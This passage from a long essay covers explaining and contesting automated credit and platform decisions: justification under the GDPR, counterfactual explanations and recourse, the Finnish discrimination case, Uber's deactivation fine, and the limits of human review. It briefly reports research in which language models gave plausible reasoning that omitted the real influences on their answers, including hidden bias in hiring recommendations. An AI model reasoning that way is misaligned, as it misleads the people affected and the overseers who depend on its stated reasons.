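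The method seems better suited to the staff who review decisions. But the researchers counted a grandmaster's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is fair because AlphaZero plays better chess than any grandmaster. A lender can't assume that its credit model is better than its reviewers in the same way. The model may have learned to avoid certain neighbourhoods for bad reasons, and reviewers trained to predict its answers would be more likely to agree with it even when it was wrong. To make the training useful for review, the lender would also have to show reviewers how the loans turned out.

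### Justification in place of explanation

If nobody can give a faithful account of a model's reasons, the law could require a justification instead, as Górski proposes. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone came to an idea, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence.

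Górski thinks the law works the same way. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or bias, but the parties receive an argument from the facts and the law. Technical explanations of AI belong to the context of discovery, and in his view they leave out the legal and social setting that a consumer needs in order to act.

He draws on guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, for what a justification should contain. The lender would say which categories of data it used and why they are pertinent, how it built the applicant's profile, including any statistics it used, why that profile is relevant to the decision, and how it used the profile in this case. It would not have to disclose the model's inner workings.

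This would help Taylor's mortgage applicant, who knew that a short loan history had counted but not why. A lender that has to explain why loan history is relevant must commit to one answer, which the applicant can challenge.

Górski notes that American courts have tolerated an unexplained score where the decision had a separate rationale. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and whose maker kept its workings secret. The sentencing judge had his own reasons and was answerable for them. When a refusal is fully automated, nobody may have had any reasons for it until someone wrote the letter explaining it.

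This difference is central to the argument of Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023). *The Case Against Explainability* identifies four functions behind the law's frequent requirement that officials give reasons. Giving reasons leads to better and more just decisions, supports due process, respects the people on both sides as agents capable of reasoning, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

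Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that these benefits come largely from the effect on a human decision-maker. An official who knows she will have to defend a refusal takes more time over it and is drawn towards a decision she can defend. She also has colleagues and appeal courts to think about. This pressure doesn't affect a model, and an explanation added after the model has produced its output does not improve that output. They conclude that explanations of AI decisions fail at the first three functions, or are unsuited to them.

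They do expect such explanations to succeed at the fourth. People accept a decision more readily when it comes with reasons, and a machine can supply any number of convincing ones. An explanation could then persuade a wrongly refused applicant to give up. They therefore suggest that a right to explanation may sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect more than it helps them.

This is a strong argument against explanations that a machine writes after the event. It is weaker against the legal duty, which falls on an organisation whose staff choose the model, the data and the cut-off score. The AP's draft would make them ask, before they deploy a model, whether they can explain it. Górski cites surveys in which banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, and in which legal requirements are among the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on explanation. That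 looks much like the discipline Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe, applied when the bank chooses its system. But it does not extend to individual applications, and no official at the phone company took more care over CK's because she might ask for reasons.

CK's case already raised the risk of persuasive but false reasons for Górski's proposal. That risk grows when a language model can write a letter for every refusal. The letters could mislead applicants even if the lender does not intend to deceive anyone, because models in the hint experiments gave plausible reasoning that omitted the real influence on their answers without being instructed to do so.

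People are also poor at spotting such reasons. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2024) had an AI system label news headlines as true or false, and found that its wrong labels misled people more with an explanation than without one. The participants could at least draw on their own knowledge of the news, whereas a refused applicant can check the lender's letter only against what she knows of her own finances.

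The Court requires an explanation to cover the principles "actually applied", which rules out an invented justification. One way to detect an invented justification is to check whether a lender follows the general rule its reason implies. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer observed that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because repayments would take more than 40% of her income, it should also refuse other applicants above 40% unless it can point to a relevant difference. An authority with access to the lender's records can check whether it did so without understanding the model.

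The applicant cannot do this herself, since she has only her own letter. The check would also often catch lenders that have good reason to use opaque models. Such a model may predict repayment better than a 40% rule because it departs from the rule in ways nobody can put into words. The lender would then have to either apply its stated rule and accept more bad loans, or stop giving the rule as its reason.

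## Credit refusals explained by what would have changed the result

A lender gives a counterfactual explanation when it tells a refused applicant which changes to her file would have led its model to accept her. The EU court suggested this kind of answer in CK's case. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving one to everyone who receives an automated decision, good or bad. In their example, a borrower learns that the lender refused him at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted him at £45,000.

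### Searching for the nearest acceptable file

Call the applicant's file x, the model f and the altered file x′. The lender's computer looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the wanted result, and the second penalizes differences from the applicant's real file. The number λ sets the weight of the first term. The program raises λ step by step until the altered file's score is close enough to the target.

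Programmers can find what would have changed a result with the tools they already used to train neural networks. They train a network by adjusting its settings until its outputs fit the data. To explain a refusal, they leave the settings alone and adjust the applicant's data until the result changes. They don't need to know what any setting means, so the method works on a network with millions of them.

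The distance measure has to handle different units, because income is recorded in thousands of pounds and time at an address in years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical person in the data is from the middle value. A raise of £5,000 then counts as a small change if incomes vary widely. Adding up the scaled changes also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two entries, so people can read them.

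"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tested several ways of measuring the distance between a student's real data and the altered data that would change the result. The tests used a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. A plain distance measure gave impossible values, such as a grade average of 8.4, or −0.3 for race, which could only be 0 or 1. With a better measure, and race restricted to its two real values, the answers made sense. One Black student would have received the average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

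### One refusal, several true answers

Suppose a lender calculates a score as 2 × income in tens of thousands + years at the current address − 3 × missed payments, and approves anyone who reaches 6. An applicant earns 30,000, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, so the lender refuses her. Any of three changes would have reversed that:

| Change to the file | New score |
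|---|---|
| Income of 35,000 | 7 + 2 − 3 = 6 |
| Three years at the address | 6 + 3 − 3 = 6 |
| No missed payment | 6 + 2 − 0 = 8 |

Suppose a lender would have approved a refused applicant if she had earned 5,000 more, lived at her address for one more year, or not missed a payment. She cannot undo the missed payment, so a letter meant as advice would suggest one of the other two changes. To choose the smaller change, the lender divides each by the median absolute deviation for that feature. If the deviation is 10,000 for income and four years for time at an address, the raise counts as 0.5 and the extra year as 0.25, so the lender would advise her to stay where she is. If the deviation for time at an address is only one year, the extra year counts as 1, and the lender would advise her to earn more.

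The lender makes this choice when it picks the distance and the data behind it, but the applicant might choose differently. Someone on a fixed pay scale can wait a year more easily than she can get a raise, while someone whose lease ends in March may find the raise easier. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest sending several varied answers, which would also help with factual errors. If the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, the applicant needs only the third row, which a letter of advice would have left out.

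### When good advice fails

Suppose the applicant gets only the first answer and finds a job that pays 35,000 in another city. She moves, and her years at the address drop to 0. Her score is now 7 + 0 − 3 = 4, lower than before. The letter was true, but only if everything else in her file stayed the same.

Research on algorithmic recourse tries to turn such statements into usable advice. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that they can act on. The paper's program considers only possible changes, which rules out becoming younger or giving up a doctorate. For linear models, which add up weighted entries as in the example above, it can also prove that no possible change would work. An applicant would then have no recourse unless the lender changed the model.

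Ustun and colleagues found that lenders can unknowingly use models that leave some people with no way to gain approval. Using records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained several versions of a model, varying a standard setting that limits the number of features. The versions were almost equally accurate, but some gave a portion of the refused customers no way to change the result, because they used a field that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A field for recent defaults could have made approval possible again.

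In another experiment, the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move some feature by 66 percentiles to gain approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. A lender or regulator could run this kind of audit before any applicant receives a refusal.

They also recognised that people may follow the advice and still be refused because they unknowingly change something the letter did not mention. The lender could list the entries that must stay the same, or ask for slightly more than the minimum as a safety margin. "Keep your address" would have warned the applicant against moving, but would not have helped her find a better-paid job nearby.

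Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, also include the side effects in the calculation. Suppose, for example, that a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Under the ordinary search, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would also bring her savings to $28,000 and her total to exactly $225,000. She would therefore need a raise of only $10,000, compared with $25,000 under the ordinary search.

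The program first works out that she has $2,500 more in savings than her salary would predict. It then applies the raise and recalculates everything that depends on salary, while keeping her extra $2,500. When Karimi and colleagues tried the method on German credit records, the ordinary search produced advice for one 32-year-old man to wait six years, while their method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. By their own measure, the ordinary advice for 50 refused people took on average 39% more effort to follow than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another.

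The 30% is the weakness, because the program needs equations for how each feature affects the others, and no lender has these for its customers' lives. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reviews this research, notes that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full set of equations. A lender that knows only which features influence which can offer advice that will probably work. The job in another city is a harder case because it changes several entries at once. Karimi and colleagues mention such cases but leave them for later work.

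Wachter and colleagues had decided against causal equations, partly because they had a different use in mind, checking a file for mistakes. Someone doing this does not need to know about side effects, since correcting a wrong entry changes only that entry. That is a good reason to use the plain method for finding errors, but not for giving advice.

### What a true answer can leave out

Lawyers and computer scientists have also questioned whether applicants can rely on these statements at all. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such statements resemble American adverse action notices, because both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. They list assumptions that people easily overlook:

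- each suggested change corresponds to something a person can do
- the spread of values in the training data is enough to compare different features
- the features matter only to this decision
- the model stays the same over time, always responds to a feature in the same direction, and gives only yes-or-no results

Any of these can fail. A lender cannot tell from the spread of incomes how hard it would be for someone who looks after a sick parent to get a raise. Paying off a debt may satisfy the lender but leave the applicant without money for rent. An opaque model might accept an income of 35,000 and refuse one of 45,000. If the lender also sets interest rates, an applicant can be approved on terms she cannot afford.

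A careful lender can address some of these problems by testing higher incomes before it writes "at least 35,000" and by asking applicants which changes are realistic for them. A careless or dishonest lender is harder to guard against because, as Barocas and colleagues observe, whoever picks the features has unchecked power. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that most situations in which people ask for an explanation are adversarial, since the two sides have opposing interests. If a lender's model relies on both income and a doubtful use of postcodes, the lender can mention only income in every refusal letter. Each letter would be true, but no applicant would have a reason to ask about postcodes. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes how the search that produces these answers can also be tampered with.

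Letting applicants test changes themselves may be better than sending them longer lists of changes that would have reversed the refusal. Ustun and colleagues' program can produce such lists, giving the easiest change for every combination of features that would work, but long lists help outsiders reconstruct the model, which lenders treat as theft. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative versions of their file. An applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her could then change only the postcode and see whether the result changes.

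The answer is reliable about the past decision, but it may not hold for the next application if the lender replaces the model. The applicant who waits a year to reach her third year at the address may find that approval now takes a score of 7. A lender could promise to honour its answer for a fixed period, as banks do with mortgage offers. But it would then have to lend to some people who are bad risks according to its newer model, so lenders are unlikely to make this promise voluntarily.

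### The Finnish loan case

A case from Finland shows how powerful such a statement can be. A company refused credit to a man buying building materials online, using a points system that took account of sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish instead of Finnish. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that the company had discriminated against him and banned the practice under threat of a fine.

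The tribunal did not need to know why women or Swedish speakers earned more points. Discrimination law restricts the use of these characteristics, so it was enough to show that they had changed the result. The same evidence would be enough if a neural network had made the decision. This is the only situation in which a counterfactual explanation gives a person nearly everything they need to contest the grounds of a decision, because they don't have to make their own argument that the characteristic should not have counted.

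Similarly, when the search changed a Black law student's race, it showed that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that this dependence does not prove illegal discrimination, since there may be a justification. They add that an answer that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each answer reveals only some of the factors behind a decision.

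The second caution means that ordinary refusal letters may not expose discrimination. A recourse program excludes sex and mother tongue because applicants cannot change them. It would have advised the Finnish applicant about other entries and left out the evidence that won his case. A lender would have to run a separate search for that evidence, or an authority would have to demand one. Even that search can miss discrimination if the model infers language from a surname or a postcode, because changing the language field alone would then make no difference.

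### Weights in place of changes

Most people who build explanation software use methods other than counterfactual explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that by February 2024 programmers had downloaded the SHAP package 193 million times, compared with 1.5 million times for DiCE, which produces counterfactual explanations. SHAP assigns each feature a positive or negative contribution to the result. LIME, another well-known method, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs.

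SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, and its attributions depend on which group the lender chooses. Suppose the lender's applicants average an income of 35,000, four years at their address and half a missed payment, and their average score is 9.5. The refused applicant scores 5, which is 4.5 points lower. SHAP attributes 2 of those points to her address, 1.5 to her missed payment and 1 to her income. If the lender instead compares her only with young applicants, who average 25,000, one year and half a missed payment, the reference score is 4.5. Her address now counts in her favour, although neither her file nor the model has changed.

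She also cannot tell from these shares what change would have been enough to get her approved. The shares explain why her score differs from the average, but the lender refused her because she missed the threshold by one point.

In this example, LIME would recover the true weights of 2, 1 and −3 because the model is a weighted sum. But with an opaque model, the weights it reports depend on how far the altered copies are from the original file. Wachter and colleagues found that such simple local models can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even when there is only one feature.

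*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten such methods from 1 to 5. For including the features that influenced a result and excluding the others, SHAP received the top mark and LIME a 2. For stability, meaning that similar files get similar explanations, SHAP received a 4 and LIME and DiCE each a 1. These scores are judgements from the literature, not measurements, and the researchers reached them by revising a first draft by ChatGPT. But DiCE's low mark fits the earlier example, in which a small change to the distance replaced one piece of advice with another.

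### Can these methods show that a refusal was wrong?

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of this kind as if they were a bank's in-house advisers. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about refused loans, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's general behaviour. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a pair of DiCE examples, and a LORE explanation, which gives one rule for the refusal and another for approval.

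The experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The general SHAP chart did worst. A small majority thought that a customer could use the DiCE examples to contest the refusal, but the experts mostly considered the examples unclear for an average consumer and inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help to assess the risk of discrimination. Another objected that changes a customer cannot make did not fit their idea of an explanation. This bears on why people are owed reasons. Someone who hears that 35,000 would have been enough knows what to change, but not why the lender thinks it right to refuse her at 30,000.

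The study had too few participants to show which method is best. Each expert saw one refusal of a customer who was a high risk and one of a customer whom the model had misjudged. Their answers differed little between the two cases.

Freiesleben and colleagues explain why the methods do so little to identify misjudged customers. Advice on recourse helps a person change her situation on the assumption that the refusal was right, whereas contesting starts from the possibility that it was wrong. They call a decision wrong if it departs from the lender's own standard. For example, a lender that accepts anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying would be wrong to refuse someone whose chance, given the facts in her file, is 95%.

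An applicant who earns 34,000 and is otherwise like the one in the example scores 5.8 and learns that 35,000 would have been enough. She may reasonably feel that she and someone earning 35,000 are similar enough to get the same answer. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval, and the lender could correct it by refusing both. Similarly, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, the model is probably inaccurate for some applicants like her, but her refusal may still be correct. Nearly every model makes some errors of this sort, so finding one gives a lender little reason to change a particular decision.

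They propose three kinds of evidence that would give a lender such a reason. The first comes from training many models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose 60 out of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant and 40 accept her. If she deserves the loan, 60 are wrong, and if she doesn't, 40 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. The lender has no good reason to prefer the model it happened to use.

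The second is a wrong entry in the file, plus a rerun showing that the correct entry would reverse the result. A counterfactual explanation is useful here because it shows that the mistake mattered. The third is relevant information that the model never received. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast this with a professor who accuses a student of cheating and then considers her drafts and handwritten notes. A borrower might similarly show that she missed her payment while she was in hospital.

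They say the GDPR arguably entitles people to all three already, through the rights to an explanation and to express a point of view. That may be optimistic for the first, since a lender would have to train and maintain dozens of models it does not use. They also set aside refusals that are accurate but unfair, such as the Finnish case, where counterfactual explanations are strongest. Their argument is convincing for ordinary mistakes. Mike (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from the law, that explanation techniques are necessary for contesting a decision but insufficient without genuine human oversight and rights to challenge.

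### When the file is free text

The files discussed so far have had columns, but a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) can recommend a refusal after reading an applicant's bank statements, emails and a letter about a missed payment. There is no obvious way to measure how small a change to such a file is. Deleting "not" from "I have not defaulted" reverses the meaning, while correcting the letter's grammar may change most of its sentences without changing any facts.

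Wachter and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in image recognition, where changes that people can barely see may flip a model's answer. The altered image is close to the original but, to the model, unlike any real photograph. They concluded that counterfactual explanations would not be reliable for this kind of data without further research. Martens and Provost developed an early method for text, which deleted words from a web page until a filter stopped classing it as adult. Deleting words from a loan application would often leave text that nobody would write.

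If a harmless rewording reverses a refusal, it gives the applicant no useful advice, but it does support a complaint because it shows that the decision depended on something the lender could not defend. Disagreement among equally good models shows the same thing. A language model can give different answers to the same text, so the lender would first have to rule out chance by running both versions many times and comparing how often each was refused.

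A lender could also ask the model what change to the application would have reversed its decision. Harry Mayne and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). When they asked language models for a change that would reverse an answer, the models usually proposed one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to work. A refused borrower could therefore be told to change more than necessary, or to make a change that wouldn't reverse the refusal. The lender can detect a change that doesn't work by running the model on the altered application, but finding a smaller change than the one proposed takes a separate search.

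Tests work better when a person decides in advance what to vary. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, such as the name. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models recommended some groups for interview more often than others, and their written reasoning did not reveal this. This method applies the Finnish question to a model that reads text, and it requires no general measure of what counts as a small change. But it finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test, so a test that swaps only names would miss a model that marks applicants down for the spelling in their letters.

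## Uber's driver deactivations and the right to human review

An applicant who finds a mistake in her file, or shows that an insignificant rewording reverses a refusal, still needs someone with the authority to change the decision. The GDPR's right to human intervention is meant to provide that person. Uber, which used software to deactivate drivers' accounts, received the largest fine so far for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

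### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The complaint concerned the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data out of the EU, and its automated disconnection of their accounts. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the AP, took over the investigation.

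Several other drivers, in the UK and Portugal, went to court after Uber deactivated them for suspected fraud. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted that Uber's anti-fraud staff had made those decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, in one of three rulings about Uber and its competitor Ola. The staff worked in Kraków, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and Uber owed the drivers an explanation. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

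In response to the French complaint, the AP fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). In August 2026 it added €824,990,000 for the deactivations, which took place from 2018 to 2022. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

The AP objected to two practices. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines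 Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine equals about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but that count covers only one year out of five and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

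Uber and the AP therefore disagree about whether a person decided the permanent cases. The best evidence would be records of who opened each driver's file, what they looked at and how long they took.

None of this depended on an opaque model. A rule that deactivates any driver below a minimum rating is easy to explain, but the explanation alone would do little for a driver whose passengers marked him down for his accent. He would need a person who could review the ratings and disregard them.

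### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published guidance on meaningful human involvement in July 2025. Its central requirement, as summarised in the Dutch government notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), is that the involvement must serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the draft the AP put out for consultation in March 2025, explains what this involves.

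Reviewers must consider everything relevant to the decision, which can include facts the algorithm never had. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma turns an ordinary sum into a suspiciously large one. Under the draft, reviewers should be able to correct such data, add factors of their own and, if necessary, contact the person. If they cannot do so, the decision may still legally count as solely automated.

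The draft also covers reviewers' working conditions, including their workload, authority and training, and the order in which they see the data. An organisation can undermine a review through its instructions to reviewers, without changing the software. The AP describes a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often.

In another example in the draft, a recruiter interviews a candidate and concludes that she lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given her 9 for leadership based on her cover letter. The recruiter starts to doubt his own judgement, partly because he cannot express it as precisely as a score. The draft does not say which of them is right, but notes that people have biases of their own and may assess some things less well than an algorithm. It says that meaningful involvement should be easy to organise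 for systems that follow written rules, but that the complexity of systems that learn from data can be a problem.

The UK now relies more heavily on review after a decision is made. In February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Organisations may make such decisions much more freely than in the EU, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about significant decisions and let those affected make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), consulted on draft guidance on the new rules from 31 March to 29 May.

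Colorado is still writing the rules to implement its law on automated decisions, and its Department of Law issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, describes her response in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. She wants reviewers to have authority to change the decision, and organisations to record at the time what a reviewer considered. Such a record would settle the dispute between Uber and the AP. She also asks for protection from avoidable harm during the review, which would matter a great deal to a suspended driver with no income. Colorado has not adopted these proposals.

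### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 makes an exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, so lawyers can argue that automation is not necessary if a member of staff could have decided instead. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would rule out this argument by applying the exception even when the decision could be taken by other means. The Commission also wanted to replace the right at the start of the article with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

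The Council's first draft dropped the restructuring, a change EDRi welcomed. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), appears to keep the wording about a right but restore the Commission's point about necessity. Under its recital 38, a company may automate a contractual decision even if a human could also take it. The existing safeguards would stay.

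White describes the provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies in the position the Council agreed on 21 October but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived. Negotiations have to wait for the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to be ready in February.

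If the May wording became law, a platform in Uber's position could more easily argue that its contracts with drivers required automated suspensions. It would still have to give every suspended driver a human review on request, so the quality of those reviews would matter more.

### A careful reviewer and a better judge

Rules like these can force a company to employ reviewers with enough time and authority, but they cannot ensure that the reviewers decide cases better than the system does.

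Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer works through all of them carefully without seeing the system's answers first. She is right 85% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the system's. The cases then divide like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 833 | 147 |
| AI wrong | 17 | 3 |

The reviewer and the system disagree in 164 cases. If she overrides the system every time, she corrects 17 errors and introduces 147. Adding the three cases that both got wrong, that leaves 150 errors, compared with 20 without review. In any one disagreement, she has about a 10% chance of being right.

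She could limit her overrides to cases where she feels especially sure. If she overrode the system in 12 of the 17 cases where she is right and 10 of the 147 where she is wrong, 18 errors would remain, a small improvement. To reduce errors at all, she has to be nearly nine times as likely to override the system when it is wrong as when it is right. That is a lot to expect of her confidence, because she honestly misjudged all 147 cases where she is wrong.

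The result changes if she can ask for more evidence. Suppose she investigates each disagreement by phoning the driver or requesting a document, and the new evidence is right 95% of the time. She then corrects about 16 of the system's errors and introduces about seven, which leaves 11 errors in total. The evidence only has to be right about 90% of the time to be worth following, even though the system is right 98% of the time, because the system's errors are much more common among the disagreements than among all cases. A reviewer who is worse than the system at judging a file can therefore still improve the results if she uses her doubts to decide which cases to investigate.

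She can also do better if she knows facts that the system lacks. Suppose 12 of its 20 errors happened because the file lacked a relevant fact, such as a road closure that explains a detour. She overturns the system's decision only when a driver gives her a missing fact that she can check. If she corrects ten of the 12 errors but wrongly overturns three correct decisions because she believes false stories, 13 errors remain. She doesn't need to understand how the system weighs detours, because she is only correcting for facts it lacked.

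The effect of review also depends on who appeals. Suppose all 20 people with wrong results appeal, along with 80 whose results were correct. If the reviewer overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it, 15 errors remain among the 100 cases, 3 from the first group and 12 from the second. Overriding reduces errors as long as fewer than about 113 people with correct results appeal. If 380 did, 60 errors would remain.

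A reviewer who would do harm by checking every decision can therefore still do good by checking only those that people appeal. But this depends on wrongly penalized people appealing, and an explanation helps them do so. If a driver learns that the system counted a particular trip against him, he can remember that a road was closed. If he hears only that he broke the rules, he may give up, or appeal without being able to say why. People also have a reason to appeal correct decisions, especially if their income is at stake, so a company can't assume that most appeals will be well founded.

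### What happens when people review AI

Reviewers usually see the system's answer before they form their own. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite grounds to doubt it. The bias is central to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), in which the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for their errors to the reviewers. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

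*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments, from 2020 to 2023, tested older systems on widely varied tasks. However, the pattern depends more on which side is stronger than on the age of the technology, and AI has since become stronger at many tasks.

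Training has not removed automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and had studied how such systems go wrong. One group received sound advice throughout and scored 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of its six cases and scored 73%. Because the cases were written, though, the doctors could not see the patient or order another test, as they could on a ward.

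A reviewer's skill may also decline. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop. But a company that relies on its reviewers being right 85% of the time should not assume that they will stay that accurate after years of agreeing with an AI.

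Breast cancer screening shows that people and AI can work well together. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The AI marked suspicious areas on each scan and scored it for risk, and hospitals used the scores to decide whether one radiologist or two should read it. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could have been due to chance.

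The trial does not contradict the calculation. It showed that AI improved the radiologists' work, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not measure how much the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions.

A German study comes closer to answering that. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed more than 460,000 women. The software showed a warning when a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Warnings on 3,959 scans led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 19 scans. Radiologists also pursued 8,032 scans that the AI had labelled normal. The rate there was much lower, about one cancer for every 400 scans, but 20 women received a diagnosis they would have missed if the AI's label had been final.

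Radiologists can follow up so many weak suspicions because they aren't making the final decision. They call the woman back for more images and, if necessary, a biopsy, which is the kind of further evidence that made the reviewer useful in the calculation. A loan reviewer has no equivalent test, and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the lender can't reliably learn which of its reviewers' doubts were sound.

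### Mercy, exceptions and samples

One reply is that accuracy is the wrong standard for judging a reviewer. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whose work the AP cites, proposes that algorithms reflect general patterns while people consider the circumstances of each case. For example, a driver's rating might fall below the minimum in the weeks after his child's death. The software would be correct about the rating, but a reviewer could still decide, without making an error, that the rule should not apply to him. The table above has no column for such decisions.

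This seems to be the best argument for keeping a person involved when the system is the better judge, and it fits the idea that people are owed reasons. But reviewers may be more merciful to people who remind them of themselves, so a company that lets its staff make exceptions will have to compare cases to see who gets them. The company also has to want its staff to make exceptions. The insurers' reviewers in the AP's example had the powers they needed but weren't allowed to use them.

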